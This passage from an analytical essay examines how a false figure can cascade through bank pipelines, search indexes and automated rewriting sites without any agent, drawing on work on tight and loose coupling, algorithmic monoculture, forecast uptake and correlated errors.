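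Neumann and Singh call for audits that trace data through all the components, but they report no experiments, so it's unclear how many more failures such audits would find. The web loop would be even harder to audit, because a chatbot's suppliers have contracts with one another, while the bank, the newsletter, the travel site and the assistant's developer may have no relationship. An auditor might find that every program did what its owner wanted, apart from the bank's extraction error.

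### Where coupling is loose

In Perrow's terms, the bank's pipeline is tightly coupled, while the web is complex but loosely coupled. How much time people have to intervene depends on how the models are linked.

| Link | Usual delay | Who could stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| One pipeline stage to the next | Seconds | Nobody, unless the designer added a check |
| Published page to search index | Minutes to weeks | The search engine |
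| Assistant's answer to new page | Seconds if a program publishes it, longer if a person does | An editor, if the site has one |
| Web crawl to released model | Usually months | The developer |

Loose coupling gives people time to act on an error but doesn't help them notice it, and the web's complexity makes it harder to notice. Coupling also tightens wherever a program replaces a person. If a site automatically rewrites and publishes whatever its search finds, a copy can appear before anyone has read the original.

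How quickly an error spreads is separate from how quickly people or programs act on it. The 17.5% figure might take a month to reach 20 banks, but if each bank's software then sets Tarn Ferries' credit limit without review, the harm happens within seconds of the figure's arrival. A loan officer who reads the annual report first would loosen the coupling between the figure and the credit limit, even if the false figure kept spreading online.

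### What holds a cascade back

The banks can still find the true passenger numbers in the annual report, and perhaps in port records. One bank that checks these sources can break the agreement among the other 19. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that competition encourages such checks, because a firm can profit from information that its rivals' shared algorithm misses. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

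*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves, in a model of hiring, that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would produce. In the example with Ana, the loss is far smaller. One of the firms hires her 85% of the time when both use the algorithm, compared with 88% when both use recruiters.

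The proof assumes, roughly, that the advice is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as the advice becomes more systematically wrong, and if nothing limits how wrong the advice can be, the possible loss is unbounded. The guarantee is therefore least useful when every source repeats the same false claim, which is the kind of error that matters most here.

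Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If there are 90 jobs for 100 applicants, ten people will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use. This answers one worry about hiring, but the number of wrong answers isn't fixed in the same way, so all 20 banks can get Tarn Ferries' growth wrong at once.

Of the objections to monoculture, Hedden and Raghavan find reduced exploration the most compelling. In their simulation, people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, a few unlucky results can put them all off the better option before they learn its true value. Separate groups with their own records are less likely to all make this mistake. Similarly, if every assistant recommends the same five restaurants, few people will find out whether a sixth is better.

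Human readers can also stop a false claim from spreading, and Spiro looked for signs that they do. He checked whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions, all open both before and after ChatGPT's release, moved towards those of the models. They did, but models and people may both have been moving towards the truth. After he controlled for this, the crowd had closed about 2% of the gap between its forecasts and the models', which was not significantly different from zero.

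This result is weak evidence that readers resist models' mistakes. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It began its second reading of the crowd's forecasts in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and the models it used for comparison came out later. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy them. The result is compatible with slow uptake, but it can't show how people use assistants now.

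Errors can also cancel out. Suppose 20 analysts estimate Tarn Ferries' revenue, each with a typical error of 15%. The average of their estimates has a typical error of about 3% if their errors are independent, but about 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging therefore protects well against independent errors but poorly against a false figure that all the analysts read in the same place.

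### Whether people supply the agency

People made choices throughout the Tarn Ferries story. The bank published its report to inform clients, and the travel site set up its rewriting program to earn money from advertising. It might therefore seem wrong to say the cascade had no agent.

The argument that these cascades can become systemic without an agent assumes only that no AI has goals and that nobody intended the failure. It doesn't assume that nobody acts on purpose, which is plainly false. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, for example, two firms deliberately choose the same algorithm because it improves each firm's chances, and neither wants the worse result that follows when both use it. Germain's hot-dog post doesn't fit the argument, because he planted the falsehood on purpose.

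The models in the bank's pipeline would pass a test for hidden goals, but their errors could cascade anyway. The people who run the pipeline are still responsible for letting it publish unchecked reports, and they can change that without changing the models.

A harder objection is that people were spreading errors long before language models existed, so the models may add nothing new. A researcher could test this with the growth condition. Suppose people's own copying contributes 0.2 to b, automated rewriting contributes 0.3, and δ is 0.3. With people alone, the claim would slowly die out. With automated rewriting alone, it would stay level. With both, it would double every 3.5 months. In this case, adding the models turns decline into growth, even though none of them has a goal and people do much of the copying. In other cases, people alone may keep an error spreading, as when scholars copy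 references from one another without reading the papers.
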